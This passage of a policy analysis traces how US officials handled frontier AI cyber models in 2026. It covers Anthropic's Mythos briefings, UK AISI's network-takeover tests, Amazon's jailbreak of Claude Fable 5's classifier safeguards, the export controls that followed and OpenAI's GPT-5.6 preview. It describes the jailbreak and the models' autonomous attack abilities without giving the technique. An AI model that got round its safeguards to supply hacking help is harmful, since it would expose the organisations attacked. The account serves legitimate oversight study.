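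Nearly everything known about what the briefings covered comes from Anthropic. An unnamed company official told Nextgov that before any outside release, Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's "full capabilities", both offensive and defensive (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). Offensive use means finding weaknesses in someone else's system to break into it, while defensive use means finding them in one's own system to repair them. The official named two of the agencies briefed, CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and utilities protect their networks.

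Anthropic gave much the same account to Platformer for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* and to Bloomberg, whose story the Miami Herald ran as *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Three outlets therefore carried the claim, but Anthropic was the source for all of them. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, cites a source "close to the matter", who may or may not have worked for Anthropic.

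An administration official hostile to Anthropic provided some independent support by complaining to Axios about the company's warnings that Mythos could supercharge hacking. The official is unlikely to have invented the warnings, but may have meant Anthropic's public ones.

No published account names an official who attended a briefing or says whether Anthropic shared test results, including the number of attempts and failures. No account identifies anything officials were told that the public didn't learn on 7 April, when Anthropic published a long technical write-up. As far as outsiders can tell, the briefings only gave officials information earlier than the public.

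### Clark's confirmation and the White House meeting

On 14 April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed the briefings, which unnamed colleagues had already described to reporters. "The government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), and promised that "we'll talk to them about the next models as well". He didn't say which officials the company had met or when. His promise about later models had no deadline and didn't specify an office, much like the voluntary commitments of 2023.

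Three days later, on 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, at the White House. Right News (2026), which republishes other outlets' stories, reports that Bessent also attended. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House called the meeting introductory and "productive and constructive", and said the participants had discussed collaboration and the balance between innovation and safety. Mythos had been public for ten days by then, and the administration was seeking wider access to it for its agencies.

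When reporters in Arizona asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had held a meeting at the White House, he said he had no idea, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax. Axios had reported the appointment in advance. Perhaps Wiles had not told the president that she was meeting the head of a company he had publicly banned, or perhaps he didn't want to be associated with it. His answer is a reason not to assume that what a lab tells the chief of staff reaches the president.

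### Which agencies got the model

In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an administration official said "there's progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon. The official said that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic's products and that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to. The Energy Department worries about Chinese attacks on the electric grid, and the Treasury about attacks on banks. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons would hardly interfere with protecting either.

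While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, one of its agencies was using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. The National Security Agency was using it by 19 April, according to a news item in The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. In May, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, called the model "a watershed moment for all of us" at a Washington event covered by MeriTalk.

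Anthropic briefed CISA on Mythos, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency had no access to the model, although more than 40 companies and other organisations did and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA could use the briefing to warn a water company, for example, that attacks were likely to get worse, but with access to the model it could also have helped the company find out which systems to repair first.

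Anthropic may not have chosen to leave CISA out. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff during the Trump administration, and Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get access. An agency can also be left out because it no longer has the staff to follow up on what a lab tells it.

The Treasury also had to wait for Mythos and was still asking for it on 17 April, whereas JPMorgan had it from the first day. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had told agencies by email that his office was setting up protections that might let them use the model. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those negotiating access for civilian agencies.

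State officials seem to have learned about Mythos mostly second-hand. On 28 April, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), that drew on Anthropic's public statements and on a description by Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to the model.

### What other governments got

The United Kingdom had better access to Mythos than any other foreign government on record, because UK AISI tested the model itself. The institute had published its findings by 17 April, when the Associated Press quoted them. It has not said when it received the model, so it is unclear whether its testing began before Anthropic announced Mythos publicly.

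European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 17 April that Anthropic was in talks with the EU about its models, including some not yet released in Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. He did not say that the Commission had used Mythos or seen unpublished results.

Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that they discussed Anthropic's new model. The Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. The reports of these meetings don't mention a briefing from Anthropic, and both central banks could have organised them based on news coverage alone. The US and UK governments are the only ones known to have had the model in April, and officials in most other countries may have known little more about it than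 what was in the news.

### Whether the warnings were true

The official who objected to Anthropic's warnings accused the company of "fear tactics" and said that it was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government". "They're succeeding," the official added. The charge is plausible, because a company fighting a blacklisting has a lot to gain if the Treasury and the intelligence agencies decide that they can't do without it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, officials should discount warnings from a lab that profits from alarm. But Anthropic was also telling a hostile administration that its product could be used as a weapon, which invites restrictions. According to TheWrap, the administration later asked it to stop widening access. An official would have found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had more reason to overstate the danger or to understate it, and by how much.

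David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar and often criticised Anthropic, took the warning more seriously. He said on a podcast that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, but that on cyber the danger was "more on the real side". His concession carries more weight because he is a critic, but his argument was about AI models in general. He said that models that write better code also find more bugs, and that a model that finds enough bugs can combine them into an attack. That is a good reason to expect a model like Mythos eventually, but it does not test Anthropic's claims about Mythos itself.

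The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder test was a simulated attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. It has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

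With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). Mythos was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so the result may understate what a patient attacker could do with it.

The simulated network was easier than most real ones in other respects. The testers gave the model access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

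These results support the briefings' main claim that Mythos could carry out much of an attack without human help. They give less support to the claim that it was "far ahead of any other AI model". Its six-step lead over Opus 4.6 is clear, but the institute called Mythos "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Clark himself said that other companies would have similar systems within a few months.

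The institute did not check Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could hardly have checked it in April, because software makers had yet to repair 99% of the flaws, according to Cyber Daily, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Some further evidence came in June. Anthropic, working with US intelligence agencies, had used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in classified US government systems within hours, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026).

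Laboratory tests could not settle Anthropic's forecast that large attacks were much more likely in 2026, because it depended on who got hold of such models and how fast everyone else fixed their software.

UK AISI published its results after 7 April. Unless it had shared them privately, US officials who acted before then were relying on Anthropic's own account or on whatever CAISI had found.

### What officials did with the warning

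On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank chief executives at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not. Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at short notice, when many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering. The meeting is one of the few events in this account confirmed by a named official, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who did so on television.

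Bessent and Powell warned the bankers about the cyber risks of Mythos and similar models, and urged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The banks could do so only if Anthropic gave them access. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing Mythos by 17 April. The Treasury secretary was therefore recommending a product from a company that the defense secretary had declared a risk to national security.

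The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that the meeting was "undoubtedly" a result of Anthropic's talks with the government. That is likely, since officials had the meeting ready on the day of the announcement, but the leaked blog post and the Axios column could also have prompted it. The bankers got no advance notice, because Anthropic made its public announcement the same day. They did learn that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve took the matter seriously. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

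Water systems and gas suppliers have much smaller security budgets than banks, and no report describes a similar meeting for them before the release. The federal government normally coordinates between such utilities and technology companies. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) pointed out that the government had spent the previous year cutting CISA, the agency that would lead this work, and was now in a dispute with Anthropic.

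The warnings seem to have affected policy. Vance had championed light regulation of AI, but he grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap. By May the White House was reportedly considering an executive order to set up formal oversight of the most advanced models.

Accounts differ on whether officials had any say in the release. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back from the public "until our officials have figured everything out". Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's leaders limited the release after the company's testers used Mythos to find bugs that it would normally take the world's best hackers to find. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic decided to limit the release and then discussed the decision with the government. Nobody has published the terms of any agreement to wait for officials' approval.

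Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the most striking thing was how much everyone relied on the judgment of a few private companies that don't answer to the public. An unwritten understanding does little to reduce that reliance, and the two sides can easily remember it differently. By June, after Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's newest models, an administration official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic a chance but that the company had let them down (*They screwed us*, 2026).

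## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The US government had forced it offline by Friday night, after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block). Jassy reportedly mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else.

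Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which followed April's Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Anyone could use Fable 5, so its safeguards mattered more. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic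 had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up.

The officials' silence is hard to interpret. No published procedure required them to answer a notification, so Anthropic could take silence as consent while officials thought they had agreed to nothing. According to several sources quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear that it expected this release to be the first test of the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June.

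### The list of organisations with Mythos

Anthropic and the White House had already fallen out over who was getting Mythos. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, gives the account of two unnamed White House officials. Several weeks before the shutdown, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, and officials approved it. The company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. According to the officials, Anthropic then took days to name them, and one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China.

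A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company had quickly cut the firm off and had not withheld its name, which it had shared with "national security partners". Both versions could be true if Anthropic gave the name to one agency and the White House heard it later from another. As far as is publicly known, nothing in writing specified whether Anthropic needed approval to add to the list.

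The evidence against the telecoms company is also unclear. Officials cited by the Post suspected ties to China, while the White House told Axios that an unnamed foreign recipient had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) notes that other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom. SK Telecom replied that "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". It had joined Glasswing on 2 June, when Anthropic added roughly 150 institutions in 15 countries, according to Herald Business. Samsung Electronics and South Korea's internet security agency joined in the same expansion.

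Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to respond with export controls, but others in the administration thought this was too drastic. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with controls at this point, about two weeks before the shutdown, but the person close to Anthropic says the first threat came on 12 June. If the White House is right, the company had some warning that it might lose the model if it made another mistake.

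### From Jassy's call to the shutdown

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within two days of the release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Jassy had a previously scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. He brought up the finding, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's most advanced models.

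Herrera and Nolan got this account from two people familiar with Amazon. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request. Officials may have asked for feedback in general terms, and Jassy may then have given it on the first call he had. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

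At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround. Six separate findings would have been much stronger evidence than one that five other companies had heard about. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

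The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's work. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the agency concluded that users could get past the safeguards, and Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. The NSA was well qualified to check the work because it had been using Mythos since April. But it was hardly neutral, since by the Post's account it had also been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

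On Friday Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which also relays Politico's reporting. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Administration officials say the company at first told them he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first contacted Amodei around noon, he joined about 75 minutes later, and Anthropic had offered other executives in the meantime.

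At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat". Amodei joined three calls with about six senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and that the officials had misunderstood it. Bessent told Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

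Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. Trump had approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving anyone abroad or any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

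Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreign customers living in America. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. British users lost Fable 5 too, although their government's institute had helped test its safeguards. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview.

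The government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

### The two accounts of Friday

David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei had refused. In a Politico story quoted by IAPP, an official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided everything by moving to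 fix the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic's side says that the first call contained a demand but no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company's public statement says that Lutnick's letter didn't explain the security concern either, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

The accounts are compatible on many points. Even on Anthropic's timetable, officials spent more than five hours, from noon until the letter arrived, trying to get what they wanted. "No details" may be accurate for the opening call, but it can't be accurate for the whole afternoon, because Amodei went on to argue about how narrow the bypass was. Anthropic had heard about the problem from Amazon and had seen a demonstration, but it may have lacked confirmation that this was the government's concern, since its statement refers to a report that "we believe is the basis" of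 the order.

The charge that Amodei refused a fix depends on what he could have done in 90 minutes. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned with it 19 days after the shutdown. If nothing quicker would have satisfied officials, then the demand to "fix it or withdraw it" left only withdrawal, which Amodei clearly declined. The company wrote the same evening that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Officials may have heard this as a refusal to fix the problem, but no recording or minutes of the calls have come out, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

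Officials may also have had a reason for the order that they did not mention on the calls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak. Albergotti could not find out which group it was or how the White House knew.

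The order gives this explanation some support. It also covered Mythos 5, which had few safeguards against hacking, so a hole in Fable's safeguards was a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5. A ban on foreigners is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals could use it just as well. Both features make more sense if officials were still angry about the list of organisations. One official told the Post that the controls would end once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who received Mythos and had strengthened Fable's safeguards.

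### How serious the finding was

Everyone agrees that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. The dispute is about whether this gave them anything dangerous that they couldn't have got elsewhere. The NSA's reported conclusion covers only the first point. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the "full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Anthropic says it exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

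Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 would not have stopped an attacker from doing what Amazon did. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this result.

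Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta Security, was the best-placed outsider to comment. She had helped renegotiate international export rules on hacking tools, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. After reading Amazon's report, she told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that blocking such work would only make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic chose to show her the report, though she told The Atlantic, in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, that the company was not paying her.

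Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. If she was right, the others could assess the harm that the ban did to defenders, but not what Amazon had found.

A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic that the jailbreak was "very serious" and that the details were classified. The government may therefore have evidence that Moussouris never saw, but it has published none, so outsiders can neither check nor rule out the spokesperson's claim. Senator Mark Warner doubted that security was the whole motive, pointing out that the same administration had weakened other export controls and been openly hostile to Anthropic.

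### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic had just filed to go public. Amazon's warning could therefore hurt its own investment, which gave officials good reason to take it more seriously than a warning from a rival with no stake in Anthropic.

Amazon had other interests, though. It supplies much of Anthropic's computing, as Tom's Hardware notes, and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. If someone used Fable 5 to attack businesses that keep their data with Amazon, Amazon would have to deal with the consequences. It also used Mythos as one of Glasswing's first members. Amazon sells cloud services to the government and develops its own AI models, so it benefits from good relations with the White House and perhaps from a setback for a competing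 model.

Each of these interests would explain the call, and so would concern about a security flaw. Jassy hasn't publicly explained why he made it. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, though he almost certainly knew how bad relations between Anthropic and the administration were. His comment to Bessent about every lab's models suggests he wasn't trying to single out Anthropic, but the account of it comes from people familiar with Amazon, who would want him to look fair. After the controls came in, Amazon stepped back from the negotiations. One of its engineers said staff were joking that the company had "snitched".

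Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Washington Post, which published the fullest account of Anthropic's earlier lapses. This complicates the record a little further. The Post disclosed his ownership in its story, and the officials it quotes had their own reasons to talk.

### A second opinion that arrived by chance

Until 11 June, officials had heard about Fable's safeguards largely from Anthropic and from testers working with the company. Jassy was another informed source, with different interests. Someone had got past the safeguards within two days, so his call corrected Anthropic's account if officials had taken "strong safeguards" to mean that nobody would.

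But the message also seems to have changed as it was passed along. Amazon's researchers wrote a technical report, their chief executive summarised it by phone for the Treasury secretary, and within a day the matter had reached the president. Jassy's general warning about all the labs had no visible effect on the order, which named only Anthropic's models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. If the Fable bypass yielded only what those other models already gave to anyone who asked, the officials were wrong to treat Fable differently from them.

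If Herrera and Nolan's sources are right about the scheduled call, officials learned of Amazon's finding largely by luck. If the call had been a week later, Anthropic might have dealt with the finding quietly, as software companies do with most reported flaws, and officials might never have heard of it. There was no published rule about which office Amazon should call. Bessent's department does not test AI models, and CAISI, which does, comes up mainly in Anthropic's account of the following two weeks.

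Officials acted about a day after the call, before anyone had published a comparison with other models and without an agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak was. Acting without this information can be right when an attack might come within hours, and a pause is easier to undo than a breach. But officials could have asked for the comparison on Friday afternoon, because Amodei was already telling them that other models could do the same. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could make labs less open with the government in future. Companies that test one another's models might also hesitate to share what they find.

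### How the models came back

Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the order reversed, and by Sunday Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. The talks were deadlocked by Tuesday 16 June. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no lab knows how to build. The next day Amodei and Trump sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France, with OpenAI's Sam Altman next to Trump.

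Personal relations had become part of the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic and the administration "just speak in different languages". Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said reduced the friction. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick addressed his next letter to Brown.

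That letter, dated 26 June, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. The government, which had first objected that Anthropic was distributing Mythos without proper approval, now chose the recipients itself and did not publish its criteria. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained in Hiru News that nobody knew how the government had picked them.

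Fable 5 took a few days longer. Axios reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree as of 27 June, and credited Lutnick and Bessent with calming the dispute. Cyber Security News reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Lutnick wrote to Brown on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 was available again the next day. In the letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Reuters account in DW.

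The main technical change was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. A fix seems to have been possible, but she seems to have been right that it would have drawbacks, since Anthropic admits that the new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the emergency of 12 June. But this is Anthropic's account, and the company was preparing to sell shares, so it had good reason to present the dispute as ending amicably and in its favour.

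Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first. With a shared scale, Jassy and Bessent could have discussed something more precise than whether a jailbreak existed. The labs and their partners would still do the scoring unless the government ran its own tests.

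Anthropic's promises to the government were more specific than the voluntary commitments of 2023. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic staff. It also promised to tell "appropriate government counterparts" quickly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards with them for testing, and send them its reports on misuse before publication. Officials should therefore hear about the next finding like Amazon's from Anthropic, even if others also contact them. But Anthropic did not set a deadline for reporting a jailbreak or say which office it would notify. The promise appears only in a blog post, not in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

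## OpenAI's previews of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026

While Anthropic and the administration argued about Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI was showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch, and the company agreed. Over the summer the administration wrote a procedure for such private dealings, but it shared the text only with companies it had invited to take part.

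### The executive order of 2 June

The procedure grew out of alarm over Mythos. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reports that around the end of April the National Cyber Director's office met technology and security companies, and separately their trade groups, to discuss what such models meant for security. In late May President Trump abruptly postponed an executive order after the White House invited top AI executives to the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed without ceremony on 2 June.

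*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the government's preview period shrank from 90 days to 30. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry".

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, concerns any "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose hacking ability is above a threshold. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified benchmark to measure that ability. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

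The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

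Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as running up to the public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by giving the government access for a day. It also doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House likewise wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. But this limit applies only to that section. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, to force Fable 5 offline. OpenAI was therefore dealing with an administration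 that had just blocked a model through export controls, even though it couldn't block one under the order.

### GPT-5.6: what officials heard and what they tested

OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable shutdown, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, and the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of partners at first.

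Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Kevin Hassett said in April that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back for officials, which may be an earlier case, although Anthropic may have made that decision by itself.

OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a blog post on 26 June, so this account doesn't depend entirely on unnamed sources. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes the post as saying that the company had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government and was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI sent the names of its first customers to officials, who gave feedback. Roytburg and Nolan call these customers government-approved, whereas OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the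 government". Neither side has explained what would have happened if an official had objected to a name, so outsiders can't tell how much this feedback differed from a veto.

Before they made the request, officials seem to have relied mostly on OpenAI's account. In its public version of that account, OpenAI said Sol, the strongest version of the model, had improved most at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. The company had also used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own systems and look for weaknesses.

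These facts are useful, but officials couldn't tell from them how hard OpenAI had tried to get Sol to produce a working browser attack, or whether a more patient attacker would have succeeded.

Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had conflicting interests in that comparison, as Anthropic had in its April warnings. The comparison made restrictions more likely, but OpenAI had also publicly called the model "competitive with" Mythos on one cybersecurity benchmark.

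CAISI then tested the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to answer questions, and they stayed in Washington during the testing, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. Axios calls this "additional testing", so the government may also have tested the model before the request. CAISI could now choose its own tasks. The company's experts could explain odd results to the testers but could also argue for a more favorable interpretation.

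The published accounts don't include CAISI's findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. The order gives the Commerce Department, which has the testers, only a consulting role.

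*OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Claims Journal, offers the best clue to what the testers found. It reports that OpenAI made "significant changes at the government's request" before the release. If OpenAI changed the model or its safeguards, the testers probably found a problem that the preview had left out or that OpenAI had thought less serious. But Bloomberg may have meant only the staggered launch.

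On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official's account is correct under the order, but it doesn't fit well with Lutnick's reported wish to see the model "tested and approved", or with OpenAI's decision to wait.

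The wait may have done OpenAI little harm. It lasted 13 days from the limited launch, and Altman had told employees he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by people in any case.

### Altman's visit in late July

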